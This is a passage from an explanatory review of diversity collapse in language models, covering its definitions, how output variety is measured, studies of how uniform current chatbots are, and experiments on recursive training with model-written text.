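# Diversity collapse in language models: synthetic data, alignment training and narrow corpora as causes

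## What is diversity collapse?

Diversity collapse is the failure of a language model to give varied answers to a prompt that has many suitable answers. A language model is a program that writes by repeatedly predicting what comes next in a text; ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on one. *Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the problem with a user who asks five times for a joke about coffee and is told each time that the coffee filed a police report because it got mugged. The joke is fine as a single reply, so the problem is only visible when the user asks again.

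Jentzsch and Kersting (2023), in *ChatGPT is fun, but it is not funny!*, collected 1,008 jokes from the ChatGPT of early 2023, using ten differently worded requests and a new conversation each time. Just 25 jokes made up about 90% of the sample, and four of them (the scarecrow outstanding in his field, the blushing tomato, the sad math book, the atoms that make up everything) made up about half of the sample. All 25 were old jokes that can be found online in the same words. Jentzsch and Kersting had wondered whether someone had hard-coded a list, but the uneven counts suggest otherwise. The scarecrow joke came up 140 times and about half of the 25 came up fewer than 20 times each, whereas random picks from a list should produce each joke about equally often.

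A model can repeat the same story in different words. When Zhang and colleagues asked for a story beginning "Without a goodbye," three samples all described a woman named Elara who vanishes, her cold side of the bed, and a man named Liam who puzzles over her disappearance. One version has a note on the fridge and another has a half-read book. A reader would say all three were the same story, even though a program comparing them letter by letter would find many differences.

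### How a model arrives at an answer

A language model writes its answer one token at a time, where a token is a word or piece of a word. At each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and the software picks one at random according to those probabilities. The same question can therefore get different answers, and how much they vary depends on how widely the model spreads its probability. A model that puts nearly all of it on one continuation at every step will produce nearly the same text every time. When a model in one of the demonstrations by Zhang and colleagues was asked to name a US state, any of the 50 would have been correct, but it answered California 95% of the time and Texas nearly all of the rest.

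Users can adjust how tokens are drawn with a setting called temperature. At temperature 1, the software uses the model's probabilities unchanged. Lower temperatures make likely tokens even more likely, and at 0 the software always picks the most likely one. Higher temperatures make the probabilities more equal. Suppose three tokens have probabilities of 90%, 9% and 1%. At temperature 2, these become roughly 70%, 22% and 7%, while at 0.5 the first rises to about 99%. Raising the temperature can reduce repetition, but it also makes nonsense more likely, because it boosts all unlikely tokens and most of them are unlikely because they make no sense.

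### From base model to chatbot

Every chatbot starts as a base model, which developers train on an enormous body of text to predict the next token. A base model continues documents, so it may respond to a question by answering it or by adding more questions, as if continuing an exam paper. Developers turn it into an assistant through further training, called post-training, and much of the argument about diversity collapse concerns which part of post-training causes it. *Is Convergence Inevitable?* (Fortier, Chen and West, 2026) describes the usual order of its stages for two families of models, Tülu 3 and OLMo 3.

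Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) comes first. Developers show the model example prompts paired with answers, and it learns to produce similar answers. The task is still prediction, but on a much smaller and more uniform set of texts. People write some of the example answers, and other models write many of them.

The next stage is preference training, which uses judgements about which of two answers is better. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers use these judgements to train a second model, the reward model, to predict how highly raters would score an answer. They then adjust the language model so that its answers score well, usually adding a KL penalty that discourages it from moving away from the version it started from. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the language model on the pairs directly, without a reward model, making the preferred answer more probable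 relative to the rejected one.

The last step in both families is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). For problems such as those in mathematics, a checker marks answers as right or wrong, and training makes the right ones more likely.

These post-training methods usually score each answer alone or against one other answer, so a model gets no extra reward for giving five different good jokes instead of the same good joke five times. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) note in *Artificial Hivemind* that alignment datasets also rarely contain several distinct answers to one prompt. This doesn't prove that post-training reduces a model's diversity, but it does mean that little in the process would counteract a loss of diversity from another cause.

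### Mode collapse, model collapse and two kinds of sameness

Many researchers call diversity collapse "mode collapse", where "mode" is the statistical term for the most common value. The phrase comes from generative adversarial networks, an older kind of model used largely to generate images, and Rios-Sialer (2026), in *The Homogenization Problem in LLMs*, observes that people apply it loosely to language models. For example, Zhang and colleagues use it to mean that a model favours a narrow set of responses over all the plausible ones. *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?* (2026), a study of why models keep writing about a lighthouse keeper named Elias, uses it to mean overfitting on a small set of samples during training. Only the second definition includes a cause, so two papers that both report mode collapse may be making different claims.

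The symptom has two forms, which Jiang and colleagues call intra-model repetition and inter-model homogeneity. Intra-model repetition is one model giving similar answers each time. Inter-model homogeneity is different models giving similar answers to the same prompt. If every company's chatbot told only one coffee joke, but each told a different one, there would be a lot of intra-model repetition and no inter-model homogeneity, and a user could hear a new joke by switching chatbots.

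Switching to another chatbot may not help much. *These Prompts Will Give You Better Jokes for Halloween*, an October 2025 blog post by the consultancy Midwest Frontier AI, describes giving the coffee request to six chatbots from five companies. Five of the chatbots told the joke about the police report. Each was tried only once, so the evidence is anecdotal. The overlap also depended on the topic, since only two of the six gave the same joke when asked for a children's Halloween joke.

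A caption in the same post calls ChatGPT's coffee joke "model collapse", which is a common mistake. Model collapse occurs over a chain of models, each trained on the outputs of earlier ones, as each new model represents the original data less accurately. Diversity collapse occurs in a single model, and could in principle occur in one whose training data contained no machine-written text. *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?* links fears of mode collapse to the growing share of synthetic data (training text written by a model), and cites research on model collapse in support. Whether such data makes a model's answers more alike is an empirical question.

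### When the same answer is the right answer

The answer to an arithmetic problem should not vary. In *Task-Dependent Evaluation of LLM Output Homogenization*, Jain, Lanchantin and colleagues (2025) sort prompts into eight types by what, if anything, should differ between two good answers.

| Type of prompt | Example | What should vary |
|---|---|---|
| One correct answer | The largest Spanish-speaking country | Nothing |
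| Several correct answers | Any one Spanish-speaking country | The answer |
| Random choice | Rolling an imaginary die | The outcome |
| Problem with a checkable solution | The number of divisors of 196 | The method, with the same result |
| Open design problem | A comfortable room that uses little energy | The approach |
| Encyclopedia question | Why Isaac Newton is famous | The factual angle |
| Creative writing | A riddle | Plot, tone, genre and the like |
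| Advice or opinion | A Mother's Day present | The view taken |

The prompts in the first two rows differ by a few words, but the same behaviour is correct for one and a fault for the other. Averaging a model's variety over all sorts of prompts would therefore mean very little. Jain and colleagues also warn that a crude push for variety could lead a model to misrepresent historical events when answering an encyclopedia question.

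Some evidence suggests that ordinary readers' sense of which answers differ meaningfully is close to these definitions. Jain and colleagues had 22 people judge whether 105 pairs of answers differed meaningfully. Half of the judges used the definitions for each type of prompt and half used their own judgment, and the two groups' majority verdicts correlated at 0.90. The study was small, and it left out the mathematical problems because the judges lacked the training to assess them.

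On contested questions, a model should not give every user the same side. It could give each user a different view, or give everyone the same survey of views. Most measures of diversity would count the survey as repetition, although many readers would think it the fairer reply.

### An early case and its correction

The phrase "mode collapse" became common in discussions of language models largely through Janus's November 2022 blog post, *Mysteries of mode collapse*. Janus, a pseudonymous researcher then at the AI safety company Conjecture, compared OpenAI's base model davinci with text-davinci-002, which OpenAI had post-trained to follow instructions.

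When Janus asked text-davinci-002 "are bugs real?" at temperature 1, it gave almost the same reply every time, that there is no one answer to the question. The model often assigned more than 99% probability to a single next token. Raising the temperature to 1.4 changed little. At 1.9 the text soon became incoherent, but until then it was still heading towards the same answer. Janus also rewrote sentences partway through a reply and had the model continue. The reply often returned to the same closing line, that it is up to the individual to decide whether to believe bugs are real. Asked for a random integer between 0 and 100, davinci spread its probability fairly evenly, with a slight preference for 42, while text-davinci-002 had a marked preference for 97.

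Janus attributed all this to RLHF and ended the post's original title with "due to RLHF". Later that month, Janus learned from several credible sources that OpenAI had not trained text-davinci-002 with RLHF. Janus added a correction at the top of the post but left the body unchanged, asking readers to substitute "mystery method" wherever it says that model was trained with RLHF. Scale AI's *How Much Better is OpenAI’s Newest GPT-3 Model?* explains that the method was a form of supervised fine-tuning on human-written demonstrations and on model-written samples that had scored highly. OpenAI did use RLHF to train the later text-davinci-003.

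Janus admits to having taken silence for confirmation. The assumption was already common, and in months of talking to dozens of people about odd behaviour "due to RLHF", nobody contradicted it. The explanation was also plausible, which made the missing fact easy to overlook. Training on prediction rewards a model for being as uncertain as the data warrant, while reinforcement learning is well known for concentrating on whatever scores best.

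The correction meant that the post's best-documented example came from a method other than RLHF, but Janus still thought that RLHF produced the same effect elsewhere. Janus retold a story from the researcher Paul Christiano about a model at OpenAI that developers had trained too hard on a reward for positive sentiment. Its text ended up at a wedding party whatever the prompt.

Four months later another Conjecture post, *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse* (2023), tested this directly. The preference for 97 did not recur in text-davinci-003, and across several prompts for random numbers the base model was not reliably the most varied of the three. One possible reason is that RLHF uses a KL penalty to keep the model close to its starting point, which ordinary fine-tuning often lacks. The post also noted that the link between RLHF and mode collapse "has stuck" regardless.

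A commenter who had generated a lot of verse with these models found text-davinci-003 much the less diverse of the two, and objected to the measure used. Measuring how evenly a model spreads its probability over the next token can miss similarities between whole texts. A model may have many ways of wording each sentence and still end every story at a wedding. The objection was based on personal experience, but the distinction is sound, and *Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models* (2024) supports it. The study tracked a series of models through controlled post-training and found that supervised fine-tuning and reward-based training affect the two kinds of diversity, in token predictions and in finished outputs, differently.

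Janus's post is still cited for the claim that RLHF causes mode collapse, despite the correction. In October 2025, Zhang and colleagues listed it first among their sources for the statement that "post-training alignment methods like RLHF" can cause mode collapse. The wording is broad enough to be defensible, since supervised fine-tuning is also post-training, but most of the evidence in the post is not about RLHF.

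### The suspected causes

Jiang and colleagues list, but do not test, three causes that earlier studies had proposed: training on synthetic data, alignment training, and too little diversity in the training data. A model trained on synthetic data would pick up patterns from the model that generated the data. Alignment training would reduce diversity because raters and reward models keep giving high scores to the same sort of answer. A model trained on text from few sources, styles or viewpoints would have little else to learn from, whether people or models wrote the text.

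These causes are hard to separate. OpenAI trained text-davinci-002 partly on model-written samples that people had rated highly, so its repetitive answers about bugs and its overuse of the number 97 could be due to synthetic data or to alignment training. Nobody outside the company could see enough of the data to tell which. Fortier and colleagues hold instead that post-training mostly reveals and amplifies a convergence already present in the base model.

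## How is variety in outputs measured, and how uniform are current models?

Researchers nearly always measure the variety of a model's outputs by giving it one prompt many times, collecting the answers and reducing them to a number. They differ over what the number should count, so the same answers can look more varied on one measure than on another.

### Wording and meaning

The oldest measures compare wording. Distinct-n is the number of different n-word runs in a set of answers, divided by the total number of runs. "Time is a river" and "time is a thief" contain six two-word runs, four of them different, so their distinct-2 is 0.67. Self-BLEU adapts BLEU, which scores a machine translation by the word runs it shares with a human one. Self-BLEU compares each answer with the model's other answers and averages the scores, so a high Self-BLEU means little variety. Both measures are still widely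 used, though they date from a time when models struggled to write anything rich, according to *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content* (Shypula, Li and colleagues, 2025).

Measuring variety by counting words can easily mislead. "Time is a river" and "hours flow like water" use the same metaphor, but they get a perfect distinct-2 score of 1 because they share no two-word sequence. "Time is a river" and "time is a thief" use different metaphors but score lower, because both contain "time is" and "is a".

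Embedding similarity comes closer to measuring meaning. An embedding model turns a text into a long list of numbers, which can be pictured as an arrow in a space with hundreds of dimensions. Its developers train it to give texts with similar meanings arrows that point in similar directions. The similarity score is the cosine of the angle between two arrows, which is 1 when they point the same way and close to 0 when the texts are unrelated. For a set of answers, researchers usually average the score over every pair.

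Wording and formatting still affect embedding measures. *Narrowing the Horizon* (2026) points out that repeated words alone bring two embeddings closer together. In *The One-Word Census*, Parikh (2026) describes a pilot in which an embedding measure rated the Chinese model Ernie 4.5 the most original of the group. On inspection, the difference came from its wordiness and layout. When Parikh made every model answer in one word, Ernie 4.5 ranked in the more conventional half.

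Measures of wording and meaning can move in opposite directions. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, compared OLMo 3's base model with a post-trained version that reasons before answering. On story prompts, a length-corrected variant of distinct-n rose from 0.23 to 0.80, which on its own would suggest that post-training made the stories far more varied. But the average distance between embeddings, which reflects differences in meaning, fell from 0.54 to 0.20.

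Karouzos and colleagues also used a classifier to detect whether two answers contradict each other. On contested questions, the reasoning model's answers had moved much closer together in embedding space but still contradicted one another more often than they agreed. Karouzos and colleagues couldn't tell whether these contradictions reflected a real range of opinions or incoherence.

### The effective number of answers

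Variety is simpler to calculate when answers fall into clear types, such as US states or names of trees. Suppose one model gives each of ten answers with a probability of 10%, while another gives one of those answers with a probability of 91% and each of the other nine with a probability of 1%.

| Measure | Ten answers at 10% | One at 91%, nine at 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Possible answers | 10 | 10 |
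| Chance that two draws differ | 0.90 | 0.17 |
| Entropy, in bits | 3.32 | 0.72 |
| Effective number, from entropy | 10 | 1.65 |
| Effective number, from squared probabilities | 10 | 1.2 |
| Different answers expected in ten draws | 6.5 | 1.9 |

The number of possible answers is the same for both models, but the chance that two draws differ is not. The chance that two draws match is the sum of the squared probabilities, and the chance that they differ is one minus that sum. For the lopsided model, the sum is 0.91² + 9 × 0.01², or about 0.83, so the chance that two draws differ is about 0.17.

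Dividing one by the same sum gives the effective number of answers, which is how many equally likely answers would produce the same amount of repetition. This number is about 1.2 for the lopsided model. It is about 1.1 US states for the model in the last section that answered "California" 95% of the time.

Entropy measures how unpredictable the next answer is. It is the sum, over all answers, of each answer's probability multiplied by the logarithm of one over that probability. With base-2 logarithms, entropy is in bits, and raising 2 to that power converts it to an effective number of answers. For the lopsided model, this number is 1.65 instead of 1.2, because a 1% answer adds almost nothing when probabilities are squared but still counts in entropy. Both figures are valid. The lower one reflects that someone who asks twice will probably get the same answer both times, while the higher one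 gives more weight to the rare answers, more than half of which would probably appear if someone asked a hundred times.

Stories and slogans don't fall into types so neatly. The Vendi Score (Friedman and Dieng, 2022) extends the effective number to answers that are partly alike. *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings* (2026) describes the calculation, which starts with a square table of each answer's similarity to every answer, including itself, divided by the sum of the table's diagonal. The eigenvalues of the resulting table show how the variation divides among independent directions. They are never negative and sum to one, so they can be treated as probabilities, and the score is the exponential of their entropy. It runs from 1, when all the answers are identical, to the number of answers, when none resembles any other.

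The Vendi Score makes similarity scores easier to interpret. Two answers with a similarity of 0.8 have a Vendi Score of about 1.4. If 50 answers all have a similarity of 0.8 to one another, the score is about 3.5, and at 0.7 it is about 5.8. *Cousins Of The Vendi Score* (2023) defines a family of scores that differ in how much weight they give rare items. Some respond mostly to rare items and others mostly to duplicates, so the same set of answers can have several different Vendi Scores.

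### The Artificial Hivemind experiments

The best-known measurements come from Jiang and colleagues in October 2025. They filtered logs of real ChatGPT conversations down to about 26,000 requests with no single right answer, then picked 100 for testing. They ran more than 70 models and reported 25 in detail. Each model answered each request 50 times at temperature 1, with the least likely tokens excluded.

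When one model answered the same request 50 times, the average similarity between its answers was above 0.8 in 79% of cases and above 0.9 in about 44%. Different models also gave similar answers, with average similarities between 71% and 82%. DeepSeek-V3 and OpenAI's GPT-4o, made by rival companies in different countries, reached 81%. Asked to describe a range of iPhone cases, both used the phrases "Elevate your iPhone with our" and "sleek, without compromising".

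Another test pooled the 1,250 answers to each request, 50 from each of the 25 models, picked out the 50 most similar and counted how many models had written them. The average was about eight. If each model had its own distinct way of answering, all 50 would have come from one model.

Jiang and colleagues asked language models for a metaphor about time and plotted the embeddings of the 1,250 answers in two dimensions. Two groups stood out, a large one in which time is a river and a smaller one in which time is a weaver.

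Jiang and colleagues also tried min-p sampling, which other researchers had designed to increase variety. It discards any token whose probability is below a set fraction of the top token's (here, a tenth), which is meant to allow a much higher temperature without producing nonsense. At temperature 2, they report fewer extremely similar answers, but 81% of pairs still had a similarity above 0.7, and 61.2% were above 0.8. This may be weak evidence about sampling methods in general, because a later reanalysis of human ratings collected by min-p's designers found no gain in variety over ordinary sampling.

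These experiments have four main limits. The prompts were short and in English. A single embedding model produced all the similarity scores. The models tested, including GPT-4o and early-2025 versions of Qwen, have long since been superseded. Finally, nobody asked people the same 100 questions, so we can't tell from this work how alike human answers would have been. Later studies have at least partly addressed each of these limits.

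### How similar is too similar?

A similarity of 0.8 means little without something to compare it with. For comparison, Jiang and colleagues reported that random pairs of answers to different requests score between 0.1 and 0.2. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, object that any two sensible answers to the same question would score higher than that, whoever wrote them, because they share a topic and much of their vocabulary. Jiang and colleagues now acknowledge this, calling the figure "not a matched baseline" in the current version of their paper.

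Schaeffer and colleagues measured how similar two answers to the same request are when they express different ideas. They took answers from 43 of the original models and grouped them by idea in two ways, by having a language model label each answer and by clustering the embeddings. The typical similarity between answers with different ideas was 0.70 using the labels and 0.72 using the clusters. Between 20% and 32% of these pairs scored above the 0.8 threshold, so two answers can pass it even if one says that time is a river and the other says that it is a thief.

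A good part of the measured sameness therefore comes from answering the same question, but not all of it. Pairs in the original results passed 0.8 similarity two to three times as often as pairs with different ideas did. That ratio is rough because it relies on the 61.2% figure from the min-p test, and the chart behind that figure seems to sort requests by their average similarity rather than count pairs.

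They also had a language model record what each answer compared time to. In the original models' answers, the river appeared in 90% and weaving in 3%, and many other images appeared occasionally. The two-cluster description was therefore wrong, but the answers still showed little variety. Among 15 newer models, the river appeared in 80.5% of 750 answers. Some of those models listed several metaphors instead of choosing one. The effective number of images was 6.2 with those lists included and 1.9 among answers that gave a single metaphor.

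Time was an unrepresentative choice of topic. Of the 12 topics that Schaeffer and colleagues tried, including love, food and the internet, it produced the least variety within each model. People have also called time a river since Heraclitus, so a model that does the same may be reflecting what people write. Schaeffer and colleagues ran a small pilot to collect human answers for comparison, but dropped it because they suspected that most of the crowdworkers had used a chatbot.

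Schaeffer and colleagues dispute the inference that answers with similar embeddings express the same idea, not the measurements themselves. Across all 12 topics, the newer models' answers had an average similarity of 0.805 within each model, close to the original result, and a second embedding model gave consistent results.

### Counting answers instead of distances

One way around the problem is to count a second answer as different only if it would be useful to someone who had already seen the first. *NoveltyBench* (Zhang, Diddee and colleagues, 2025) uses this definition, so two stories with the same plot and different character names count as one. (This is a different Zhang from the first author of *Verbalized Sampling*.) The researchers labelled 1,000 pairs of answers by hand and trained a small model to make the same judgement. The model was 79% accurate on 100 new pairs, or 71% according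 to an appendix, so small differences between the scores of language models mean little.

They then drew ten answers from each of 20 models for 1,100 prompts. Most of the large models gave fewer than three different answers in ten. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the lowest average, at 1.76, slightly below what the lopsided model in the worked example would score. Llama 3.2 1B, a tiny model, had the highest, at 6.74. Within the Llama and Gemma families, the largest models were much less varied than the smallest.

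To compare the models with people, eight of the researchers answered 100 of the prompts. When asked for the best car to get in 2023, they named eight different cars, while GPT-4o recommended the Toyota RAV4 Hybrid five times out of five. When asked five times to roll an imaginary 20-sided die, GPT-4o answered 14, 17, 15, 17 and 13. The researchers gave more varied answers than most of the models tested, even though they all came from one institution, and a wider group would probably have varied more.

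All those models are now old. Parikh's census is the best source on recent ones, covering 105 models up to GPT-6.1, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8. Parikh gave each model 96 prompts, eight times each, asking for a one-word answer such as the name of a tree, a tool or a cheese, and counted exact matches instead of using embeddings.

Oak made up 95% of the trees named, and hammer 95% of the tools. In 28 of the 96 categories, one answer made up at least 80% of responses. When the prompt was just to pick a word, 46% of the answers were "serendipity". Models that avoided the most common answer tended to agree on the next one. For example, mustard made up 91% of the condiments other than ketchup. The one-word limit on answers doesn't explain this uniformity, since oak was just as dominant when Parikh removed that limit.

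Parikh also compared the models with people, using a study from about 2004 in which US undergraduates listed members of various categories. The models' answers were more concentrated than the students' in 18 of 20 categories. When listing trees, 31% of the students named oak first. In the 14 categories with complete human data, the effective number of answers was 2.2 for models, with each model given one vote, and 8.9 for people. Countries were an exception. The United States was the first answer for 66% of the students, but the models named it only twice in 820 answers.

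The comparison is inexact because the students wrote lists and the models gave single answers. It is still the closest thing to the human baseline missing from the Hivemind experiments, although naming a tree is very different from writing a story.

Parikh also found that researchers often don't get the settings they request. When the census was repeated at temperature 0, which should remove nearly all variation, 47 of the 105 models varied as much as before, including every Claude model and every GPT model from GPT-5 on. Of 25 models that let users switch reasoning off, 22 gave more conventional answers with it on. These tests measure models as companies serve them, so they can't always show how much of the sameness comes from the model itself.

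Variety in longer writing can be measured similarly, by counting character names. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde, 2026) examines stories in English, Spanish, French and German written by 20 models, some of them variants of one another. It measures the chance that two characters picked at random from one model's stories share a name. The average was about 7%, equivalent to using around 14 names equally often. For Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite it was 19%, equivalent to about five names.

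Elara, Elias and Leo were among the most common names in all four languages. Parents' preferences alone don't explain this. Leo is a popular name in French, but 16.6% of characters had the name, compared with 0.7% of babies in the national records. English had the most repetition, so results from English prompts alone may slightly overstate the problem in other languages.

### Are models becoming more uniform?

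How varied outputs appear depends on what one counts. Wright, Masud and colleagues (2025), in *What and Whose Knowledge?*, studied factual claims instead of creative answers. They asked 27 systems about 155 topics, from democracy to K-pop, using 200 request templates for each. Another model split the responses into 70 million claims, and software grouped claims that implied each other. The score was the effective number of different claims, calculated from entropy as in the table above.

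The more varied a model's outputs are, the larger the sample needed to see its rarer claims, so samples of equal size would make repetitive models look closer to varied ones than they are. Wright and colleagues corrected for this by estimating what share of each model's full range of claims they had seen, then trimming the samples until that share was the same for every model.

Variety had risen over the previous three years in every model family except Qwen, with especially large gains for Gemma 3 and GPT-5. The top 40 Google results for a topic still contained at least 18.7% more variety than GPT-5, the most varied model, with effective numbers of 3,110 and 2,621 claims. Letting models consult search results increased variety considerably, and smaller models were again more varied than larger ones.

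This test is more generous than asking the same question 50 times, because 200 different requests will draw out more of a model's knowledge. It also doesn't measure accuracy, so a new falsehood counts as much as a new fact.

Patel, Crossman and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLMs becoming similarly creative?*, found the opposite trend, with different companies' models giving increasingly similar answers. They compared 68 models released between March 2023 and July 2026, matching each only with other companies' models from the same period. On a standard creativity test that asks for unusual uses of an everyday object, such as a shoe, the average distance between companies' answers (one minus their similarity) fell from about 0.50 to below 0.40. On Jiang and colleagues' 100 requests, it fell only from about 0.34 to just above 0.32.

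The first drop is substantial, but it may partly reflect the length and layout of the lists rather than their ideas. Patel and colleagues embedded each model's whole list of uses as one text, so models that had come to write lists of similar length and layout would look more alike, just as Ernie 4.5's layout made it look original. They say that sentence structure and organisation still need checking.

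The two trends are compatible because Wright and colleagues measured the range of facts within each model, while Patel and colleagues measured how similar different companies' models are. A new model can produce a wider range of facts about K-pop than its predecessor and still suggest the same uses for a shoe as other companies' models.

In the census, newer GPT, Gemini, Grok and Qwen models tended to give more conventional answers than older ones. Claude models did too until Claude Opus 4.5, the most conventional of all 105 models, but several later releases were more distinctive. When Parikh compared large and small models separately, there was no clear trend across the main companies as a whole. The sameness that Jiang and colleagues reported in 2025 persists, but the evidence that it is getting steadily worse is weak.

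### Why quality has to count

A model that prints random tokens would score very high on most of these measures. The same problem, in milder form, makes it hard to compare models, because a weak model's mistakes count as variety. A model can also be more varied than a prompt calls for.

*NoveltyBench* has a second score that allows for this. It assumes a user who, after each answer, has an 80% chance of asking for another. A repeated answer earns nothing, and a new one earns its rating out of ten from a reward model. Llama 3.2 1B, which gave the largest number of distinct answers, scored only 2.81. GPT-4o scored 3.27 with fewer than half as many. The small Gemma 2 2B had the best score, 4.63, so allowing for quality didn't simply move the big models back to the top of the ranking.

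Jiang and colleagues found that reward model scores match human opinion less closely when several answers are about equally good, so the rating itself is a weak point.

Shypula and colleagues avoided that difficulty by measuring variety in computer programs. They rewrote 108 competition problems so that each prompt described the input and left the model free to decide what to compute. A program counted as valid if it ran on every test input without an error and returned something. Two programs counted as the same if they gave the same outputs. The score was the number of different valid programs divided by the number of attempts.

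One study compared Llama base models with versions trained by supervised fine-tuning, DPO or reinforcement learning. On measures that ignored quality, preference-trained models were often less varied, as the usual account predicts. On a new diversity score that accounted for quality, they scored higher than both the base models and the supervised fine-tuned models.

For example, suppose a base model writes 100 programs, of which 20 run and all 20 are different. A preference-trained model also writes 100, of which 80 run, but those 80 include only 40 different programs. The second model's working programs are more repetitive, but a user still gets twice as many different ones to choose from. Shypula and colleagues likewise found that preference training reduced variety among valid programs but increased the number of valid programs by more than enough to make up for it.

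The overall result was similar on 100 creative-writing prompts, although GPT-4.1 mini had to judge both the quality of the stories and how much they overlapped.

This result leaves the question about post-training partly open. Running without an error is a low bar, and base models' programs often fail it because the models haven't been trained to follow instructions. The preference-trained model is therefore the better tool for someone who wants 40 usable programs. But repetition among the good answers is the relevant measure of whether training narrowed the model's range, and by that measure it did.

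Karouzos and colleagues tried to separate the loss of wrong answers from the loss of variety among correct ones, using tasks with checkable answers. They measured how far variety fell between the base model and its post-trained versions, first among all answers and then among correct ones. On a test of following instructions, such as keeping to a set format, 83% of the fall remained among correct answers. On a set of short programming problems, 38% remained, so most of the variety lost there had consisted of wrong answers.

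## Does training on model-written text narrow a model's outputs?

Most research on synthetic data as a cause of diversity collapse concerns recursive training, in which each model learns from text written by the model before it. In lab experiments, recursive training reduces variety, though how much depends on what happens to the original human text. Developers more often train a model just once, on a stronger model's answers, and this can also reduce variety.

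### How rare answers disappear

The simplest case is a "model" that is only a table of answers and their probabilities. Each new generation comes from drawing n answers at random from the previous table and using their frequencies as the new probabilities. If an answer comes up 7 times in 100 draws, its new probability is 7%.

An answer with a probability of 1% will be missing from 100 draws about 37% of the time (0.99 to the power of 100). Its probability is then zero, so no later generation can produce it. If it does appear, the risk of losing it in the next generation is similar, and after ten generations it is gone about 84% of the time.

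The rare answer's probability stays at 1% on average, because the times when it turns up twice or three times make up for the times when it vanishes. But an answer can't return once its probability reaches zero, so the number of different answers can only fall, until one is left. Each answer's chance of being the last one equals its original probability, as Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) point out in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, the *Nature* paper that made the subject widely known.

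The expected chance that two draws differ is multiplied by 1 − 1/n in each generation. Any two draws from the new table copy answers in the sample of n. With probability 1/n, they copy the same answer and must match. Otherwise, they copy two separate draws from the old table, which are as likely to differ as any two draws from that table. Population geneticists use the same formula for the loss of gene variants in small populations.

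This table starts from ten equally likely answers, where two draws differ 90% of the time:

| Draws per generation | Two draws differ after 10 generations | After 100 generations |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 81% | 33% |
| 1,000 | 89% | 81% |
| 10,000 | 90% | 89% |

With large samples, then, diversity is lost very slowly. In *Position*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) note that the expected time until only one answer remains grows with the sample size. They estimate that, with roughly a quadrillion tokens of public text, people could train trillions of models before noticing the onset of total collapse.

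Rare answers disappear much sooner than common ones. Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally (2024) proved in *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training* that the number of generations it takes to forget a word is roughly proportional to how often the word occurred in the original corpus. A fact that appears three times has about a 5% chance of being absent from the next generation's text and a 60% chance of being gone within ten generations, whether the corpus contains a million sentences or a trillion.

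Shumailov and colleagues describe two other errors that real language models make. A network may be unable to represent the data, as when someone fits a single bell curve to data with two peaks and puts most of the probability in the gap between them. Training may also fail to find the best fit. Both errors can add answers that nobody gave, as well as remove real ones. However, a language model gives at least a little probability to almost any text, so an answer missing from its training data is still possible.

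How developers sample the text can matter more than any of this. In the earlier example, sampling at a temperature of 0.5 raised the most likely token from 90% to about 99%. If the next model learns those probabilities perfectly and its developers also sample at 0.5, that token reaches 99.99%. The alternatives nearly disappear in two generations, even without bad luck in sampling, because the low temperature shifts probability toward the most likely token each time.

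### The first experiments

In work first released as a preprint in 2023, Shumailov and colleagues tested recursive training on OPT-125m, a small model from Meta. They fine-tuned it on Wikipedia articles, had it write a continuation of every passage, and trained the next generation on those continuations alone. They measured each generation's perplexity on real Wikipedia text. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts a text. A score of 20 means that the model was as uncertain, on average, as if it had been choosing between 20 equally likely tokens.

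Perplexity rose from 20 to 28. When each generation also trained on a random 10% of the original data, performance got only slightly worse. The text itself deteriorated more obviously. By the ninth generation, a prompt about medieval church towers produced a list of jackrabbits with black, white, blue, red and yellow tails.

These numbers are a poor measure of variety. Later generations produced more and more text that the original model scored as highly predictable, but also some that the original would never have written. Shumailov and colleagues also generated the text with beam search, which looks for a highly probable continuation instead of drawing one at random. That would narrow the text even if sampling caused no loss.

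Guo, Shang and colleagues (2023), in *The Curious Decline of Linguistic Diversity*, measured variety directly. They used a larger version of the same model to summarise news, complete research paper abstracts, and write stories from Reddit prompts. They trained Model 1 on human writing and each of the next five models only on its predecessor's output. The table shows variety in wording as distinct-3 and variety in meaning as the average distance between sentence embeddings.

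| Task | Measure | Human text | Model 1 | Model 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News summaries | Wording | 0.811 | 0.685 | 0.492 |
| News summaries | Meaning | 0.466 | 0.472 | 0.466 |
| Abstracts | Wording | 0.750 | 0.483 | 0.295 |
| Abstracts | Meaning | 0.404 | 0.394 | 0.371 |
| Stories | Wording | 0.706 | 0.442 | 0.386 |
| Stories | Meaning | 0.437 | 0.414 | 0.425 |

Most of the loss of variety in the stories' wording occurred before any training on synthetic data. Distinct-3 fell by 0.264 between the human stories and Model 1's, and by 0.056 over the next five generations. Guo and colleagues sampled the stories at temperature 0.7 and excluded the least likely tokens, which probably explains part of the first drop. For news summaries, the five synthetic generations reduced variety more than the first step did.

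Sentence structure in the stories also became much more uniform, and its variety score fell from 4.23 to 1.96 between Model 1 and Model 6. Variety of meaning barely changed, and Guo and colleagues concluded that synthetic data affects form more than content. But they also found that the stories became less coherent, and incoherent text can score as varied in meaning because its embeddings stay far apart. In the abstracts, later models had learned to link to code and data, and they filled their text with one invented web address after another.

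Guo and colleagues then used the story task to test two things that developers do in practice. Discarding the 20% of synthetic stories that a classifier rated least grammatical made the decline considerably worse, probably because such filters tend to keep common phrasing. Adding fresh human stories, which made up about a fifth of each training set, helped only a little. Including original data had improved perplexity more in Shumailov and colleagues' experiment, so a remedy that keeps a model's predictions accurate may not keep its outputs varied.

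### Keeping the real data

Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, objected that new text is usually added to old text instead of replacing it. They trained small language models, of 9 to 125 million parameters, from scratch on a collection of simple children's stories. Each generation wrote a new collection as large as the original. The models got steadily worse at predicting held-out stories when the new stories replaced the old ones, but when the new stories were added to all the earlier ones, later generations predicted as well as the first or better.

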